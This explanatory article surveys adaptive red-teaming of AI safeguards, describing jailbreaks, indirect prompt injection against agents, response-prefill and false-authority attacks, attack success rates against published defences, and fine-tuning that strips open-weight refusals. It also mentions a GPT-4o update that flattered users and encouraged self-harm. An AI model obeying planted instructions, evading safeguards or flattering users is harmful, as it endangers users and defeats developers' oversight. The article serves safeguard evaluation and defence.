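# Adaptive adversarial testing of AI models before release: hosted models and open weights

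## What safeguards are and what it means to test them adaptively

Adaptive adversarial testing is the practice of attacking an AI model's protections with permission, and changing the attack whenever it fails, in order to learn whether those protections would stop a determined person. Developers do this before they release a model, and government institutes and independent research groups do it as well. The people who carry out the attacks, together with any programs they run, go by the name of a red team. What they attack are the model's safeguards: in the definition of UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, technical interventions by developers that keep users from drawing harmful information or actions out of a model. (UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.)

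The tests centre on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons and on cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, began with these harms because models are already highly capable in these areas and because developers have worked hardest on guarding against biological weapons and offensive hacking. If the safeguards fail in those two areas, they are probably no better elsewhere.

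### From training to release

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of web pages and other writing. The pretrained model will continue almost any text, including dangerous text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using further examples and feedback to teach it to answer usefully and to decline some requests.

Most safety testing takes place between the end of post-training and the release date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanies a release, describes a fairly typical process. The company saves snapshots of the model during training and also has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. It runs most of its tests in-house, on the final snapshots unless it states otherwise. Outside evaluators get versions with and without the training against harmful answers,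 and the company considers their findings when deciding whether to launch.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an even earlier checkpoint. The model had to pass an evaluation of its own conduct before the company would use it internally. Before the public release, OpenAI replayed jailbreaks (inputs that get past safeguards) from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of attacks with its latest attacking programs.

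Safeguards need testing after release too, because people keep inventing new attacks. UK AISI therefore asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, and plan regular reassessments before judging whether the case is good enough. Some reassessment is close to continuous. NeuralTrust, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for reusable jailbreaks, and that the search continued after the model's release.

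### The layers of safeguards

Suppose someone types a dangerous request into a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. An input filter, usually a smaller AI model that classifies text as permitted or forbidden, may block the request before the chatbot responds. If the request gets through, the chatbot may refuse it because it was trained to do so in post-training. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs that the answer will be unsafe. Another kind of monitor checks activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, for patterns that tend to precede harmful text. An output filter checks the answer itself. Afterwards, the company can search its records for abuse and ban the account.

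Refusal training is a model-level safeguard because it changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Training a model to follow its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones is also model-level. Filters, monitors and account bans are system-level safeguards, which operate separately from the model. OpenAI reasonably counts activation monitors as system-level too, because although they read the network's internal activations, they are separate programs that somebody has to choose to run. In GPT-5.6, according to NeuralTrust, such a monitor can pause an answer midway while another check determines whether to block it or let it resume. A fast classifier also checks every conversation for biological or cyber topics and sends suspicious ones to a model that reasons about whether the reply breaks the rules.

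Providers use several layers because each has known weaknesses. Timm and colleagues note that rewording or disguising a request often gets it past a filter that reads only text. They recommend designing safeguards to hold when one layer fails, as engineers design an aircraft to land with one engine out. They also provide rare data on which layer stops a request. They sent 360 undisguised harmful requests to four models, ten times each, and recorded how often the provider's system rejected a request before the model produced anything. For Claude Fable 5, the rate was 100% in every domain. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 97% or higher in biology and zero in cyber. Yet Gemini complied with none of the cyber requests either, so they must have been refused at a later stage, most likely by the model itself. A user sees much the same result in both cases, but a tester has to get past different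 safeguards.

Much of a model's protection can sit outside its weights. Anthropic states that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, but their safeguards differ. Fable, which anyone can use, has additional safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive ones and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's classifiers will also block some harmless or borderline work, but it is harder to tell how much. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes Anthropic's figures for the earlier Fable 5, in which over 95% of sessions ran with no intervention that lowered performance. The same article calls the biology and cybersecurity filters "quite sensitive".

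A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular setting. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report on each major configuration they offer instead of once per model. It also finds that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and omit some others, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

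The discussion of filters and bans so far assumes that the developer runs the model. A hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, runs on its provider's servers, and users can reach it only through a website, app or programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, Anthropic screens the queries that reach its hosted models and can close accounts, whereas a downloaded model comes with no such filters and nobody can withdraw it. Developers lose control once they publish the weights, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but whoever holds the weights can retrain the model until it complies. The best open-weight models trail the best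 hosted ones by only a few months.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether a model is safe may be asking what it can do, whether it refuses direct requests for something harmful, or whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to defeat them. These questions need different tests and can have quite different answers.

Anthropic's report on Fable and Mythos 5.1 gives results on capability, plain harmful requests and resistance to attack, any one of which could be mistaken for the overall safety result. The company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In its cyber testing, the company had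 found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

If a model knows nothing useful about pathogens, it hardly matters whether it answers questions about them. Once it knows something useful, preventing misuse depends on its safeguards. OpenAI reports capability and safeguards separately for GPT-6 Astra. It places the model at its "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also states that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, but that resistance does not reduce the model's underlying capability.

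Confusing these questions leads to predictable mistakes. A tester who measures capability on a model that keeps refusing may mistake the refusals for a lack of capability, which is one reason to test a helpful-only version. The opposite mistake is to assume that a model that refuses plain requests will also withstand attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with only one of the 360 plain requests that Timm and colleagues gave it, but 231 of an expert's attacks each worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in at least one domain.

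Resistance to attack is also the hardest of the three to establish, because the result depends on who attacked and how hard they tried. One reliable jailbreak proves that a vulnerability exists, but failing to find any proves much less. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reported that two of its four models withstood every attack in the study, but added that this was "not a certificate of safety", since the result covered only those attacks.

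### Static and adaptive attacks

The choice of attack can determine whether a test finds a weakness, as an invented example shows. A developer gives a chatbot a password, tells it to keep the word secret, and wants to know whether it will. One tester writes fifty questions in advance, some direct and some indirect, sends them all, and finds that no reply contains the word. A colleague sends one question and reads the answer before writing the next. The chatbot declines to reveal the password but adds that it would rather not talk about birds. The colleague asks about birds, then about birds that live near water, and by the ninth message has worked out that the password is "heron". A filter that blocked any reply containing the password would not have helped, because the colleague could infer the word without the chatbot saying it.

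The fifty prepared questions are a static attack, which the tester fixes in advance and does not change in response to the model. The conversation about birds is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs for a specific defence and revises based on its responses. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) similarly describes the advantage of adaptive attacks as letting an attacker who reads each response learn where the defence works and where it fails.

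A static attack can still be sophisticated. Timm and colleagues call an attack "dynamic", their word for what most of the field calls adaptive, only if it searches against the live target. If an AI model rewrites a request ingeniously but never sees the target's reply, the attack is static. A scripted follow-up message is also static, because its wording doesn't depend on the target's answer. By this definition their whole study is static, including the attacks that an experienced red-teamer assembled by hand. They left dynamic methods for later because each one needs its own search against the target, which is practical for a handful of requests but impractical across hundreds of requests and over a thousand attack variants. Fixed attacks need no such search, are repeatable, and put the same test to every model. Replaying old jailbreaks, as OpenAI did with Astra, is a sensible way to check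 that a repair has lasted, but it gives little warning of what an attacker will try next.

The insistence on adaptive testing comes from computer security. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the nineteenth-century rule, associated with the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works. Machine-learning researchers relearned the rule with image classifiers. Variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke their published defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier mislabel them.

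The effort behind an "adaptive" attack varies widely. Nasr and colleagues want attackers to change their strategy to counter the particular defence and to spend considerable resources on it. They assume ample computing power, and they also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker may query the defended system for at most ten rounds. Both uses of the word are legitimate, but a defence that survives ten rounds has passed a much easier test, and readers can't tell from the word alone which kind of test was run.

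### Jailbreaking and agent hijacking

In a jailbreak, such as the password example, the user is the attacker, and their input gets the model to give help that its safeguards were meant to prevent. The attacker may be someone else when the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, because it then reads a lot of material that its user did not write.

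CAISI's *Technical Blog*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines agent hijacking as an attack that plants malicious instructions in data an agent may take in, causing it to perform unintended and harmful actions. Researchers also call this indirect prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one of the messages might contain an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The attack exploits an old weakness in computing, because an agent generally receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one input, with no firm boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read.

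In a prompt injection, the user is the victim and has asked for nothing wrong. A filter for questions about nerve agents would not catch the attack, since the planted instruction may ask for something as ordinary as sending an email. Nasr and colleagues observe that jailbreaks usually aim to produce harmful content, whereas injections aim to harm particular people, for example by stealing private data or deleting files. In CAISI's test scenarios, the agent is given a legitimate task by the user and encounters a planted one along the way. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the planted task.

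Attacks here can also be static or adaptive. In the web-agent benchmark, the non-adaptive attacker shows every defence the same default pop-up and landing page, while the adaptive one rewrites them after seeing how the agent reacted. Adapting an attack can make it much more effective. When CAISI and UK AISI red-teamers built attacks specifically for an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%.

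That model is long out of date, and newer ones resist attacks better, but they are still vulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a later public contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones too, but success against a less robust model was a poor predictor of success against a more robust one.

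## Why refusal rates and fixed attack lists overstate protection

To measure a refusal rate, testers send a model a few hundred harmful requests and count how many it declines. The result is an average, and averages work well for hazards that don't adapt to the protection. An engineer who knows how often storms of each height occur can estimate how often a sea wall will fail, because the wall's weak points don't affect the storms. But an attacker searches for weak points, choosing each attempt after seeing how the model responded to the last one.

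An attack's success rate is the share of harmful requests on which it obtains help. A plain refusal test measures this rate only for an attacker who makes the requests directly. A test with a fixed list measures it for each attack on the list and often reports the mean. The developer needs to know the highest success rate among all the attacks an opponent could find. No attack on the list can exceed that maximum, so, grading errors aside, the result is either accurate or too low.

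A low mean success rate can hide an attack that always works. Suppose that 999 attacks out of 1,000 never work and one works on every request. The mean success rate is 0.1%, but anyone who finds that one attack can get the model's help with every request and can post the attack for others to copy.

Test results also depend on which requests are chosen. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes companies investing heavily in protection against some kinds of misuse and much less in protection against others. A model can then look robust in its system card, yet within days people are posting toxic text they got from it.

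### The precedent of image classifiers

Defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier, had already failed in this way. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which they published with Anish Athalye a year later, showed that some defences had passed their inventors' tests because they made the gradient hard to compute. The gradient shows an attacker which small changes to the pixels will push the classifier towards a mistake. Without a usable gradient the standard attack failed, but images that fooled the classifier still existed, and an attacker who searched differently could find them.

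Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined a later group of defences in 2020, and *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) traces today's adaptive tests of language models to the method in the 2020 paper. According to Nasr and colleagues, one approach did give meaningful robustness. Developers trained a classifier on attacks while a program kept improving those attacks against it, but this protected only against the kinds of attack that the program had used.

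Computer security has long had a stricter standard. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the design, and they define security against every attacker with a given amount of computing power, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet. Evaluators have no proof that a chatbot's safeguards meet this standard, so the best they can do is act as attackers themselves and try as hard as they can to break the safeguards.

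Adaptive testing is harder with language models than it was with image models. A program using little computation could break most image defences more reliably than any person could. Text does not allow the same small, smooth adjustments, because changing one word may change the reply unpredictably. One well-known gradient-based attack makes 256,000 queries to tune a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and experts working by trial and error still routinely do better. Many researchers therefore tested new defences on lists of old jailbreaks, or ran a generic attack with little computation. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than the practice in image classification a decade earlier.

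### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) measured how much such testing had inflated the results reported for 12 recent defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested each defence largely as its inventors had, on the same benchmarks, but with attacks that could adapt.

The team used four families of attack. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal numbers to adjust the text. Reinforcement-learning attacks have a language model propose inputs and learn from a score for how well each one worked. Search attacks keep a pool of candidates and have a language model produce variations on the promising ones. The fourth family was attacks written by the 500-odd people in the online competition. For each defence, the team chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed.

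| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt tuned against known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
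| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters text with a separate classifier | Search | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | Search | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filters text with a separate detector | Search | Above 90% |
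| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a detector model from repeating a secret word | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the agent's actions | Search | 95% |

The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. On the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data, the rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching was as low as 1%. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had beaten the defence and not merely fooled the scoring program.

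The three defences that change the prompt made no measurable difference to the types of attack that worked. Training on known attacks taught models to resist those attacks and little else, as it had with image classifiers. Many of the successful injections read like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages. The filters already produced more false alarms than the other defences.

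The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, as Nasr and colleagues warn. Each defence kept its original test, so "success" meant different things. Against StruQ the attacker had to make the model print a set phrase, against Circuit Breakers to obtain harmful content, and against Data Sentinel to make the model do a different task from the one it had been given. The attacker's advantages also varied. For example, the search attack on the filters had access to their confidence scores, which an outsider attacking a commercial product may not get.

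The study is also less useful to a developer worried about weapons, because the team tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks and tested the other ten defences against prompt injection. They also attacked most defences one at a time, whereas a large provider runs several layers at once. They do report getting past combinations of filters, so adding layers doesn't guarantee protection, but the table doesn't show how a full commercial system would have performed.

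The human attackers did at least as well as the programs. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON, with only limited information about their targets. On a selected set of scenarios that both groups attempted, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%. A scenario counted as broken by the humans if any one of them broke it, so the 100% does not show that a typical participant beat the program. The collective figure is still relevant because a released model also faces many attackers, and only one of them needs to succeed.

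A test described as adaptive can also overstate protection. JBShield is a defence that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activations. Its inventors modified a standard attack to target it and reported a 0% success rate. Derya and Sunar designed a better attack, which succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. Against the version of JBShield that also tries to correct the model's behaviour, they reached up to 30.7%. They then built a replacement defence and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

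So a defence can survive a serious adaptive test, at least one run by its own designers. But JBShield had also survived its designers' tests, and Derya and Sunar's replacement would be more convincing if it withstood attacks by someone with no stake in it.

### Two open-weight models that refuse plain requests

The 12 defences were mostly add-ons from research papers, but FAR.AI found the same gap in two of the most capable open-weight models.

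In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request. They then tried three attacks, and success rates ranged from 98% to 100% in every domain.

| Family of attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
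|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, reused unchanged | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Response prefill (writing the start of the model's answer) | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The quickest attack was also the most successful. Someone outside the team had already posted it on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It needed only the ordinary message box. The other two attacks needed control over the system message, and one of them, response prefill, also needed a way to insert text into the reply. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacker lost little quality by using the jailbreak.

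Struppek and colleagues describe these attacks as within reach of low-skill attackers. That is clearly true of the public jailbreak, which someone can copy without understanding it. The times for the other two come from people who break safeguards professionally, and a beginner might take much longer. The team worked entirely through DeepSeek's official programming interface, so any filters the company was running there did not stop the attacks either.

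Six months later, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported much the same for a newer model. Moonshot, the Chinese lab that made Kimi K3.1 Pro, had removed cyberattack material from its training data to limit misuse, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model complied with 0.3% of plain requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With a response prefill, compliance rose to as much as 99.4%. The attackers used the same short text every time, so each further request took almost no extra work.

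The two models had nearly identical refusal rates, 100% and 99.7%, but neither rate predicted the effect a few lines of text would have.

A near-perfect refusal rate may not even hold for plain requests in general. In UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the institute gave Kimi K3.1 Pro hacking tasks on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attack and defence, and the model refused none of them. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because FAR.AI's requests were openly harmful, while a hacking exercise need not reveal any harmful purpose. But a person who wants to break into a network can also describe the job as an exercise.

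### What fixed tests are good for

No real attacker has unlimited resources, but Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They leave the question of how hard it is to break to future research. They argue that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that encryption does. This standard is fair for a researcher who claims to have solved the problem, but too strict for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, since a safeguard that takes months to break will stop most of the people who might misuse the model.

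The objection does little to justify relying on refusal rates, however. An attack written by someone else broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a quarter of an hour. Because people share jailbreaks, the relevant budget is that of the most capable attacker willing to publish, which may be far larger than a typical user's. Some safeguards do cost more to break than others, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that the cost varied by a factor of over a hundred among its four hosted models. Testing with plain requests cannot reveal this difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly all such requests but was one of the two cheapest models to break.

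Adaptive tests may reveal a defence's design to the attacker, although companies keep the details of their filters secret. The tests of MELON give a rare measurement of the effect of secrecy, which helped only a little. The search attack succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew everything about the defence and 76% when the attacker knew nothing.

The better argument for fixed tests is that they are easy to run and repeat, and their results are easy to compare. Results from adaptive tests are harder to compare. In *GuardVal*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a method in which one language model keeps revising its attacks on another, but they concede that scores from two different sets of evolving attacks cannot show which model is more robust, since one model may have faced harder attacks.

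Buyers, journalists and regulators need comparisons, and two current projects provide them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with the firm's own test of common adversarial techniques. It also measures whether models still answer harmless requests. An average over fixed questions suits this last measurement because ordinary users are not looking for questions that a model will wrongly refuse.

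Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares how well 54 models resist jailbreaks, using attacks from public red-teaming competitions. Its main figure is the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt, which is 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on biological weapons. This figure doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, fifty of them would give about a 96% chance of at least one break. In practice, they aren't independent. Some requests may keep failing however often someone repeats them, which lowers the chance of a break, while an attacker who learns from each failure raises it.

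Fixed lists also become less reliable over time. Many contain material from the internet, which may also be in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues use the term "false safety" for when a model does well because it was trained on the questions. Writing new questions by hand avoids this at first, but once the list is public, developers can tune their models to it, deliberately or not. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, but the attacks on a private list still don't adapt to the model being tested.

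Passing a fixed test is some evidence of protection, but how much depends on whether a weak defence would also have passed. A defence trained on the attacks in the test will do well whether it is strong or weak. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. A pass is better evidence if the developers never saw the test attacks. It shows that those particular attacks fail, and that attacks copied from the internet probably will too. That would keep out some careless or opportunistic attackers, which is also the benefit Nasr and colleagues see in filters.

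A failed test is much easier to interpret than a passed one, because an attack that reliably works is evidence against the safeguard, however old or crude the attack. No pass proves that a safeguard is secure, but withstanding a determined adaptive attack is far stronger evidence than passing a list of old attacks.

Developers therefore have good reason to run fixed tests first, and to treat any failure as decisive, before they spend money on people and programs that adapt their attacks. For example, the jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every domain was already public, and replaying it before release would have taken about 15 minutes.

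## Stating the threat for hosted models and for downloadable weights

An adaptive attacker can always try another method, so a red team needs to know what it is trying to find out and when to stop. Evaluators settle this before testing by writing a threat statement, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, what access, skill, time and money they have, and which outcome would count as failure. Without one, an attack may succeed only because the red team had more resources than any plausible attacker, or be unsuccessful only because the team gave up too early.

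*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) states the threat for an imaginary company with a hosted assistant. The attacker is a novice who works alone, has little or no experience in the relevant field and has less than $30,000. The novice wants to cause large-scale harm by one route, such as writing a computer virus, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The safeguards fail if the assistant adds more than a set amount of expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths per year or financial damage.

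A test can't measure expected harm directly, so the evaluator also needs a result that a red team can produce. Clymer and colleagues have experts write harmful requests that represent the chosen route. They then record how many of these the red team gets answered and how long it takes. If any single harmful reply counted as failure, hardly any model would pass. But if only a universal jailbreak counted, meaning one reusable trick that works on most requests, a model could pass even though anyone could get the harmful answers one at a time in an afternoon.

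### Describing the attacker

Companies often describe attackers vaguely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers. The start-up Magic described someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack. Other companies wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Nvidia and Cohere described no attacker at all. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their models' weights, have disclosed little on the subject.

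Zhang proposes six attributes for describing an attacker: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five tiers. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and Zhang based them on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. A budget of $30,000 is therefore realistic for a lone attacker, but it would badly understate what an organised group could spend.

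Two attackers who both seem "moderately capable" may call for different tests. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate student of microbiology who works alone for months with under $1,000 and access to a university laboratory. The student already knows the science, so the evaluator should measure whether the model helps with planning, and should recruit expert participants. The other is a group of five criminals who want money within days. They have a larger budget but know little about their target, so the evaluator should measure whether the model supplies the missing knowledge.

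Zhang's profile of a graduate student is careful but leaves the most important detail unclear, which is whether the student can run a model on a system they control. Zhang writes that the student has minimal experience with AI beyond consumer interfaces, yet places them in the tier of people who can do this. Someone who can run a downloaded model doesn't have to get past a provider's filters, as a chatbot user does.

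The profile then determines how hard the red team should try. Testing jailbreaks may be enough if the attacker can only write prompts, but if the attacker can alter weights, the team needs to train the model further. The attacker's money and time help determine whether the team gets five attempts at a task or a hundred. Zhang recommends setting all this in advance, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. This keeps a developer from deciding afterwards that a successful attacker was unrealistically skilled.

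No red team can match everyone who will attack a popular model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests compensating by giving testers advantages, such as looser filters or full knowledge of the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues similarly want red-teamers who are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for.

### The five principles of the UK AI Security Institute

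The threat statement belongs to the first of five steps that UK AISI recommends for evaluating safeguards. In that step, developers turn rules for users into requirements for the safeguards. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". The requirement should specify the attackers it covers and any assumptions behind it.

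Developers next write a safeguards plan. UK AISI sorts safeguards by what they do. System safeguards, which include refusal training and filters, stop people who can use the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep attackers from using the system at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary company that has all three kinds. It uses refusal training, filters and bans, checks customers' identities, pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains its model and filters on new jailbreaks every 24 hours.

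The third step is to document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The evidence can come from red-teaming the whole system or single parts of it, from fixed sets of questions, or from automated attacks. UK AISI wants outsiders either to gather some of the evidence or to review it. Testing parts separately can be practical. If a company kept banning its own red team, the testers would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the testers continue, tell them when they would have lost an account, and add a time penalty. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get round the identity checks.

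The fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment. In the worked example, the red team keeps searching after release, watching social media and black markets for new methods. The company forecasts its risk a month ahead because it assumes it may need that long to notice and correct a problem.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment are good enough, and writes a justification. UK AISI sees value in sending the justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version with the sensitive details removed.

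These steps suit a hosted model best. A developer that publishes weights can still state requirements, gather evidence and make a decision. But it has few access safeguards to list, and reassessment may uncover a new attack that the developer cannot stop. The principles also do not cover protection against theft of the weights, which could put a hosted model in the same position.

### What changes when anyone can download the weights

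*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out 16 unsolved problems with the safety of open-weight models. Many stem from the control developers lose when they publish the weights. The table shows what this means for an attacker.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model run privately |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and start of the answer | The provider decides what users may write | The attacker writes everything |
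| Filters | The provider runs them on every request | The attacker can switch them off |
| Weights | Out of reach, unless the provider offers fine-tuning | The attacker can retrain or edit them |
| Logging | The provider can record and search conversations | The developer sees nothing |
| Bans | The provider can close accounts | There is no account to close |
| Patching | A repair reaches every user | A repair reaches only those who install it |
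| Recall | The provider can withdraw the model | Existing copies keep working |
| Time | Until the provider repairs or retires the model | Unlimited |

Some hosted models sit closer to the right-hand column than others, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose official interface allowed response prefills.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show that a developer can recall a hosted model but not downloaded weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month.

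For a hosted model, the evaluator should test the whole system that users will interact with. A jailbreak that works on the model does not help an attacker if the output filter blocks the response, but it shows that only the filter stopped the attack.

For open weights, the evaluator should give system-level safeguards no credit against someone who runs the model privately. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same point about access restrictions and input and output controls. Filters may still be worth publishing alongside the weights, but they should not be counted as a defense against determined attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that filters guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and that other companies can build them into products.

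A downloaded model's refusal training may offer little resistance even before anyone retrains the model to remove it. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task during hacking tests, and that the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. Open-weight models also need tampering tests, which measure how well refusals survive changes to the weights.

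*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional engineering teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. A hosted provider can try to admit some of these groups and exclude others, but published weights are available to all of them. A professional team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

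Attackers will also have tools that testers do not have yet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warns that later research by others, such as a new framework for running agents, may draw more out of a model than its evaluators could. A hosted provider can then test again and change its safeguards, but a developer that publishes weights can only allow a margin of safety in advance, and nobody knows how large it should be. Tse and colleagues propose treating open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than hosted ones. They also want developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced group could get from it through fine-tuning. The proposal has some credibility because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, helped write it.

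Few developers work this way so far. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation standards the paper proposed, and most met none.

### Between hosted and open

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data without receiving the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through such a service on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid its safety training. The experiment refutes the claim in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that only open-weight models face changes to their weights. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* goes too far in concluding that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness untouched,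 because the provider can still inspect the training data, filter the altered model's answers and withdraw the service. Customers can disguise harmful data, however, and Casper and colleagues list detecting it as an unsolved problem. Evaluators should therefore add tampering tests for any hosted model that customers can fine-tune, and run them with the provider's checks switched on.

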